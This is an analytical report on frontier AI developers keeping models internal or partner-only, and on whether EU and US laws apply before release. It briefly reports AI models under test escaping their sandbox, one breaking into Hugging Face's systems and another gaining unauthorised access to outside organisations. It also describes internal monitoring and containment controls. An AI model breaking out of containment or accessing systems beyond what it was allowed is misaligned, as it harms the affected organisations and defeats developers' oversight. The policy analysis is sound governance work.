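# Withholding frontier AI models from release to avoid regulation

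## Release, internal use and partner-only access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build them. A model is released when its developer makes it available to the general public or to any paying customer, through an app, an interface for programmers or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer's own staff have access earlier, and often use the model for the company's coding and research weeks or months before release.

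Many government rules for frontier models apply only after release. A developer could therefore keep its strongest model for its own staff, or share it with a few partners, and avoid some legal duties while still profiting from the model. Developers also withhold models for reasons unrelated to the law, because a model may be dangerous, expensive to run, or too useful to hand to competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies.

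### From training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on general sale in September 2026, is easy to trace because OpenAI published the dates of several steps. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing, at a site in Texas. It was the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

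Researchers test snapshots of a model while it is still being trained, and at this stage they are its only users. OpenAI announced on 7 August that its internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

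At this stage, the safeguards apply to the environment where the model runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes sealed-off computing environments, tighter limits on internet access, and automated monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company had tightened these controls after other OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

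Internal deployment means using a model within the company that built it, as distinct from building or testing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, Astra first had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as its developer intends. It then went through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available to staff as a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision. OpenAI encrypted the model's snapshots, narrowed access to them, and continued monitoring.

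Partner-only access, in which a developer gives a model only to a limited set of chosen outside organisations, came next. On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to the organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and said paying ChatGPT customers and programmers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI called 3 September the release date, but on the definition used here, release came slightly later, when any paying customer could use the model. That had happened by 8 September, the date of AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), so the partner-only stage lasted five days at most.

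Astra's public release in September came with a different set of safeguards, aimed at outside users. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Separate classifiers screen for misuse. Advanced cybersecurity work remained partner-only, limited to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

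Anthropic makes the same split by selling one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public but limited Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Access to Mythos 5's successor is still limited to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Whether a model counts as released can therefore depend on the version.

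Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out a model the public can also use, even if staff rely on it to write training code or run safety tests. The objection is sound, because a developer can use a model internally whether or not it has released it, and can also leave an unreleased model unused. A developer must keep a model unreleased to avoid duties that depend on release, and usually must also use it internally to profit from avoiding them.

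How safeguards inside a company compare with those outside is less certain. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, expect weaker ones inside. They point out that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. Stix and colleagues make a similar argument but call it speculative because outsiders see so little of internal use. Astra is a partial counterexample because OpenAI built its monitoring for internal use and then extended it to customers. However, this followed a serious incident and involved a model the company already thought dangerous.

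### How long models stay inside

The internal-only period is the time during which a developer uses a model internally but has not released it. Some such period is normal, and its length has varied a good deal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after what it described as six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) treats those six months as the period of internal use. In a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck counts about seven months from the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text.

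OpenAI took longer to release o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Buck puts the wait at ten months, from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. By this count, OpenAI kept an advance to itself for ten months, but staff may not have had a finished o1 to work with for all of that time.

Both waits predate the main laws at issue. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, the following month. Developers evidently had enough reason to hold back a model for half a year or more without those laws.

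Release has since become quicker. Buck attributes the change to competition and doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the recent example with the clearest dates, was used inside the company for six weeks before its announcement in April 2026, and then went only to selected partners. The three weeks often quoted for GPT-5 are weaker evidence because, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, that was how long an outside evaluator had the model, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Some models are still held back for longer. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted that an OpenAI model with gold-medal results in a mathematics olympiad would stay unreleased for months.

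The trend could reverse. Buck expects a developer with a secure lead to feel less pressure to release, particularly if its models are speeding up its own research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer thought AI companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are opinions from a small group of people close to the work.

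### Why duties attach at release

A release trigger is a legal condition that makes a duty apply only when a developer releases a model or supplies it to someone outside the company. For example, a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a detailed report on a high-risk model when it places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business.

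Kwon and Casper trace this design to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product, then sells it, and that the harm occurs after the sale. This is true of most goods. A kettle with faulty wiring endangers hardly anyone while it sits in the factory, so regulators can wait until the manufacturer wants to sell it. Sales are also easy to observe. Once a product is out, customers complain, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart, so a regulator can learn a great deal without relying on the manufacturer's word.

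Frontier models do not follow this sequence because the developer can be the model's heaviest user. Unlike a kettle being tested, a model can help design its successor well before any customer has access to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude, the company's model, as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

Some laws apply before a product is sold. Kwon and Casper point to drug companies, which must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins, and to nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site. In both fields, lawmakers accepted that the hazard exists before anything reaches a buyer. Some AI laws have moved in the same direction, with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly mentioning internal use. Withholding a model therefore removes only some of a developer's duties.

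### When withholding is regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity to fall outside a rule while keeping most of the benefit the rule was meant to govern. The term comes from finance. Before 2008, banks moved loans into legally separate vehicles that needed less capital, and kept earning from the loans. The practice is usually lawful, so it concerns rule-makers more than prosecutors.

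For a withheld AI model, the label fits when three conditions hold together:

- A legal duty depends on release, so that withholding the model avoids the duty.
- The developer would have released the model if the duty had not existed.
- The developer still uses the model.

A developer can withhold a model to avoid regulation only if releasing it would trigger a legal duty. If the developer would have kept the model back anyway, the law did not cause the decision, even if the result is convenient for the developer. A developer that shelves the model altogether gives up the benefit along with the duty, so the rule has acted as a deterrent. Regulation need not be the only reason for withholding a model, as long as the developer would have released it without the regulation. Delay also counts, so a developer that releases a model in September instead of March because of regulation has withheld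 it for six months.

Four cases show how the test works.

OpenAI held Astra back in August 2026 because its own tests had found a hazard. It kept using the model internally under restrictions, and some legal duties in some places would not have applied until release. But it released Astra within a month of announcing the problem, once it judged the new safeguards sufficient, and there is no sign that it would have launched sooner under laxer law. California and New York require developers to follow the safety plans they publish, as Delaney and colleagues explain, so a delay under a company's own policy can be legally required. However, OpenAI's policy also required safeguards for internal use, so withholding Astra did not exempt the company from them.

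A model may also cost too much to serve. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's limited first release gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". One interview participant expected companies never to release their largest models, and instead to use them to train cheaper ones for sale (distillation). Keeping a model internal is an ordinary business decision if running costs alone would have prevented its release. But if the model would have just covered its costs without the expense of complying with regulation, and is kept internal because of that expense, it meets the test for withholding to avoid regulation.

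A model withheld to keep it from rivals is the hardest case to distinguish from arbitrage. Delaney and Acharya ask, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" A developer that withholds a model for this reason avoids every release-dependent duty and uses the model intensively, but it would have done the same without regulation. Only its motive distinguishes this from arbitrage, and outsiders cannot observe motive. The risks inside the company are the same whatever the motive. Classifying a case as arbitrage therefore helps predict how developers will respond to a new rule, but is much less useful for judging how dangerous a withheld model is.

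The last case is a model withheld only in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that Meta had delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of its web app 71 days late, although programmers there had access at the same time as Americans. A legal motive is more plausible here than in the other cases, because the developer has shown it is willing to release the model elsewhere. The law may not be AI law, however. GovAI suggests that clearer guidance on data protection helps to explain why such delays have become rarer, and the Claude 3 Opus delay, in 2024, came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. A regional hold can meet all three conditions for the European duty. Europeans go without the model, but it is not hidden, because it is still on sale in the United States,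 where anyone can examine it.

Withholding a model is most concerning when the developer does not release it anywhere, would have released it if not for a legal duty, and keeps using it for its own research. The questions are how often all three conditions hold and how the risk changes when they do.

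## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is never released

Lawyers dispute whether a developer's duties in the European Union depend on release. Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, so they must infer from its definitions whether it covers a model that stays inside the company. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that it often does, though he calls the question open. His argument is fairly strong if the developer's European staff use the model, but weak if the developer keeps the model entirely outside Europe. In both cases, much depends on two sentences in Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that support opposite readings.

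### Models and systems

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers, the companies that develop AI and supply it under their own name, wherever they are headquartered. It covers a provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, or puts an AI system into service there, but it does not mention putting a general-purpose model into service.

The omission matters because Article 3 includes own use in its definition of putting into service, which covers only systems, but not in its definition of placing on the market. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority) or "for own use in the Union". Placing on the market covers both systems and models, whether or not anyone pays.

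A model is the trained network. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, tools and permission to run code. GPT-6 Astra's weights are a model, and the coding agent that OpenAI's staff used before the launch was a system built on that model.

Most of the Act's requirements for frontier developers apply to the model. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model. The heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples,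 and an agent that writes research code is not obviously a high-risk use. A developer would therefore avoid most of the Act's requirements if the Act covered its internal system but not the model inside it.

### Four routes into the Act

Pistillo finds four ways in which internal deployment could bring a developer under the Act. All of them start from AI systems.

- Own use: the developer puts a system into service by giving it to its own staff. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside the company and users outside it.
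- The market: the developer places a system on the market by using it in its own business. The Act leaves "commercial activity" undefined, but the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation on other goods includes use in a trader's own business.
- Deployers: the developer or its staff use the system while located in the Union. Nothing in the definition of a deployer requires the system to come from another company.
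- Output: the developer runs the system abroad, but people in the Union use what it produces. Pistillo's example is a company that automates its research overseas and shares the results with European staff.

The own-use argument is the strongest of these because the phrase "own use" appears in the Act. Pistillo himself has doubts about the market argument. Few people would describe a company using its own software as "placing it on the market", and reading the term that broadly would leave hardly any difference between it and "putting into service". The deployer argument applies to the user of a system, but the duties for frontier models fall on the provider.

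The use of a system's output in the EU is the broadest basis for applying the Act, and the least settled. Slaughter and May explain that lawmakers included it partly to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and then bringing back the result. Read literally, it could also cover a provider in India or the United States because someone shared a single AI-generated post in Europe. The Commission has since indicated, in guidelines on a different part of the Act, that incidental or unforeseeable downstream use should not be enough on its own to bring a provider under the Act.

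### Recital 97

The obvious objection is that none of these routes brings an unreleased model under the Act. Lawmakers applied "putting into service" to systems but not to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) further weakens Pistillo's argument, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, an unreleased model that helps to design its successor is therefore not a general-purpose model under the Act.

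Pistillo has three replies. He first extends the market argument from systems to models, but accepts that this reading may not prevail. He relies more on Recital 97, under which a model counts as "placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and then sells the system or puts it into service. Nearly every useful internal model is part of a system, since a bare model cannot edit code or run experiments. If giving the system to staff puts it into service, the model inside counts as placed on the market and the duties for models apply. Finally, he argues that the opposite view would oddly make the Act cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

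The same recital contains an exclusion, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Under it, the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion prevails over the sentence about integrated models.

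The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the use of a model in internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union. Internal use is therefore excluded only if it meets neither condition. Pistillo cites this example in support of his view but quotes it only as far as "internal processes", which makes it look broader than it is.

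The Commission leaves what counts as essential to case-by-case assessment. An internal model that checks every customer request to the company's chatbot is probably essential to the service. A model that decides which job applicants to interview affects people's rights. A model that designs and tests parts of its successor is harder to classify. A regulator could argue that the successor is a product and that the company depends on the internal model to build it. The developer could reply that the internal model's help is not essential because it built earlier models without it. That reply is closer to the ordinary meaning of "essential" as long as people can still do the work, but it becomes less convincing as more of the research is automated.

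Another problem is that recitals help courts interpret an act but cannot override its articles, a principle Pistillo himself relies on when he rejects a generous reading of Recital 109. A court might decide that Recital 97 cannot bring a model under the Act if Article 3(63) excludes it. But the exclusion for purely internal processes also appears only in the recital, so it is open to the same objection. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

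### The exemptions for research

A company that uses a model to automate AI research might claim the exemption in Article 2(6), which covers systems and models that a developer has built and deployed specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly. A model that the legal department also uses has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the developer puts the resulting system into service.

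The Act doesn't define scientific research or product development, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up production in a pilot plant is product development. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves, or reverse-engineering a network to see how it computes, would count as scientific research. Making GPUs run more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in current products would not.

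The analogy to chemicals law is loose, as Pistillo acknowledges. Scientific research can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, describes it broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. But even without the analogy, a frontier model that staff use as a general coding agent fails the test because research is not its "sole" purpose. A developer that trained a separate model only for research would have a better claim, though it would still have to explain why research towards its next commercial model was not product-oriented.

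Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a system into service or places it on the market. Pistillo replies that this exclusion covers training and testing only until deployment begins, whether internal or external. His reply assumes that a developer's own use of a system counts as putting it into service, so it adds no support to the earlier argument for that view. In practice, internal use can also widen in stages, as Astra's did, and a developer that wanted to stay outside the Act could describe a long period of it as testing.

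### A developer in the United States, with and without a Dublin office

Even if Pistillo is right about everything so far, the use has to be "in the Union". If a developer's staff and servers are all in the United States and it gives its internal model to nobody else, it has not put a system into service for own use in the Union, because none of the use happens there. It also has no deployers in the Union and, in the ordinary sense, has placed nothing on the Union market.

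The Act might still apply because of where the model's output is used. Nobody in Europe uses that output if the model only writes research notes that stay in California. But if it writes code for a chatbot that Europeans use every day, a regulator could argue that they are also using the model's output, and that this is foreseeable. The same argument would cover almost any foreign software company whose programmers use AI and whose customers include Europeans. The Commission's example of essential internal processes supports a slightly better argument if the chatbot could not run without the internal model. Otherwise the developer is probably outside the Act.

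Suppose the same developer has engineers in Dublin who log in to the internal coding agent. Pistillo cites staff access from EU offices as an example of own use in the Union, and suggests that such staff could also be deployers even though the company built the agent overseas. The model inside the agent would then count as placed on the market under Recital 97, unless the exclusion for purely internal processes applies.

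The servers are still in the United States, and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how "in the Union" will be interpreted. The Blue Guide refers to first use within the Union by the end user, which suggests that the engineer's location matters more than the server's. However, the developer can avoid the question by cutting off the Dublin engineers' access and not sending them the model's research results. This would make one office less productive but would not affect the American research. If the Act covers internal use, it gives developers a reason to keep their strongest models from European staff, as they have sometimes kept products from European customers.

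### When each duty begins

If the Act covers a model, its developer must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, which on the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run. Developers can help show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which takes the same approach. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout the model's life and to continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

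The Code's detailed Model Report, however, is due only at market placement. According to the passages Pistillo quotes, the report has to describe how the developer has used the model, including in building and overseeing other models, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. A regulator interested in internal use would want this information but, on the ordinary meaning of market placement, would not receive it until the internal-only period is over. A developer that plans to release a model in six months has to do the risk assessment now and can report on it later, but a developer that never releases the model may not have to do either.

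Withholding one version of a model may not keep that version outside the Act, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If Europeans can use a version with safeguards, the covered model also includes the "helpful-only" version that staff use and any stronger version the company trained further from the same base. To stay outside the Act, the developer would have to keep everything from that run off the EU market.

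A developer may be able to get round this by distilling a large model into a smaller one for sale. If the smaller model comes from its own pre-training run, the large one could remain a separate model that never reaches the market. The smaller model's compute total also need not include the compute used to train the large one, although it must include any compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. Slaughter and May warn that such "student" models could fall below the 10²⁵ threshold while keeping many of their teacher's abilities. The developer would then avoid the systemic-risk duties for both models, unless the Commission designated the smaller one.

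### The duty to notify

Article 52 requires providers to contact the regulator much earlier. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. A notification may therefore be due before training is complete. Under the guidelines, it mainly needs to include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it.

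It is less clear whether a developer must notify the European Commission about a model it never intends to release. The Commission tells providers on its AI Act help page to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and does not mention release there. Its *General FAQ* refers instead to models "to be placed on the EU market", and the guidelines address companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on that market. This narrower reading fits the Act better, because a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market.

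A developer that expects to release a model in Europe eventually must therefore notify the Commission early, even if it holds the model back for half a year. If the developer has decided never to release the model there, it could choose not to notify, and the Commission would have difficulty proving that it had planned a European release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this would not affect a model used only inside the company.

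*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted this year, left these powers intact. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the main changes were to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those in regulated products, and to ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual content. Neither change settles whether the Act covers internal use.

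The AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews, links the requests to two incidents in the summer, when an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) describes a similar incident with a Gemini model, which Google has since reported.

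The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, before either company had placed the models on the EU market, so they raise the question of how far the Act applies before release. A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

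Scannell's reading is closer to the text. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use "for its intended purpose". When a system breaks out of a test, the developer has not supplied it, and breaking out is not its intended purpose. Even if the Commission's view prevails, the Act would cover an unreleased model only after an accident with effects in Europe. The official's remarks do not settle the more common case, in which staff use a model every day and it never escapes. The AI Office is at least following the subject. In November it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on technological developments, including the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

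## Which American duties depend on release and which do not

American law is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that stay inside the company. California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier AI law that mentions internal use, and in all three the main duty triggered by release is to publish a report on the model. The federal government relies on a voluntary review scheduled by the planned release date, so it hardly applies to a model that its developer doesn't intend to release.

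### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and later fine-tuning counts towards it. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

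Neither test mentions release, so an established company stays under the law no matter how long it withholds its newest model. But a laboratory that relied on investors' money and had no sales could remain below the revenue threshold and avoid most of the duties, however capable its model was.

The event that matters for release is what SB 53 calls deployment. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and whether selected partners fall within that exception is a question in itself. The text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, sorts the duties as follows:

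- On deployment: the developer publishes a transparency report, at the latest on the day it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one.
- On becoming a large frontier developer: the company publishes a safety framework, follows it, and reviews it at least once a year.
- During internal use: a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
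- After a critical safety incident: the developer reports to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- At all times: the developer may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

The transparency report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far it involved outside evaluators. A system card like the one OpenAI published for Astra is enough if it contains this information.

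The framework also covers unreleased models. In it, the company must explain how it protects "unreleased model weights" and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition is limited to harm that occurs because the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The risk can come from the developer's own use of the model as well as from deployment.

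Developers must also report incidents that occur before a model's release, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If nobody was hurt in a break-in like that, the developer would probably have to report it only if it fitted the exception.

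California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for a model withheld for national security work.

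### What "extensively" leaves open

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest the law comes to a check before internal deployment.

The law requires a developer to describe its approach in a framework and then follow it, which is weaker than directly requiring a review. If the developer promises that a named committee will review a model before more than 100 staff use it, the attorney general can sue if that review is skipped. A violation is much harder to prove when the developer has promised only to consider risks at appropriate times.

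SB 53 does not define "extensively", so the developer can decide what to count. It might count users, computing power, or the number of tasks that a model performs without supervision. Suppose ten researchers use a new model to run thousands of automated experiments. A developer that counted only users could treat this use as small and postpone its review. Yet the experiments could be among the company's largest uses of AI by computing power, and this kind of use is the most likely to speed up the development of the next model.

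A developer that gives staff access to a model in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra, could similarly claim that internal use became extensive only when most staff had access, and put off its review until then. OpenAI, however, evaluated Astra's behaviour before the first stage.

The gap is narrower because "extensively" does not apply to every duty. The requirement to assess and manage risk from internal use omits the word, so a framework must address small-scale use too. The summaries for the Office of Emergency Services aren't limited to extensive use either, but they depend on the company having made an assessment, and the company's own framework largely determines when it makes one.

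### New York and Illinois

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated on purpose. They share compute and revenue thresholds and much of their wording, including the phrase "extensively internally". They differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
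|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
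| Company disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call its differences from California's law minor but meaningful. One difference is that the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services issue rules to implement the act, which could define how much internal use counts as using a model "extensively". California's SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on updating only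 its definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers.

Withholding is also more useful in New York because the state's law covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly there. A model on general sale will almost certainly have users in New York, but the law does not cover a model that the company trained in Texas and lets only its Californian staff use. As with the Dublin office, the developer would have to deny any New York employees access to the model.

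In New York, one duty begins before release. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement with the same daily penalty.

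Illinois's larger innovation is requiring independent safety audits of frontier developers. It became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither of the other states has an equivalent.

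Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section that covers both the framework and the internal-use summaries. A developer cannot avoid the audit by keeping its best model internal. The company must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. The auditor will still mostly judge the company against its own promises, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

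Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit requirements take effect a year after the rest of the act. The act sets no later date for incident reports or internal-use summaries, so, as worded, it requires these from developers starting in January 2027.

### The federal executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It orders agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

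The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which had worried the industry.

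Whether the scheme covers a model that the developer never offers to partners depends on the part of the scheme. The NSA can assess a model "under development", and nothing in that phrase requires a plan to release it. But the 30 days of access count back from a planned release to partners, so without such a plan there is no date to count from. The developer could still offer the government access, though the order does not provide for this. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order leaves "other trusted partners" undefined, so even the date of a planned release may be open to dispute.

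A developer can decline to take part in this review, so it does not need to withhold a model to avoid it. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Withholding a model to avoid the review would therefore not meet the first condition for regulatory arbitrage, that a legal duty depends on release.

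Declining a review may become harder in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the scheme could become something developers feel obliged to follow, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their launch schedules. The administration has also used compulsion outside the scheme, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If refusing a review came to carry a real penalty, a developer releasing a model would face a delay of up to a month, which it could avoid by keeping the model internal. That delay is short for a company already willing to hold back a model for half a year.

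### The unpublished August framework

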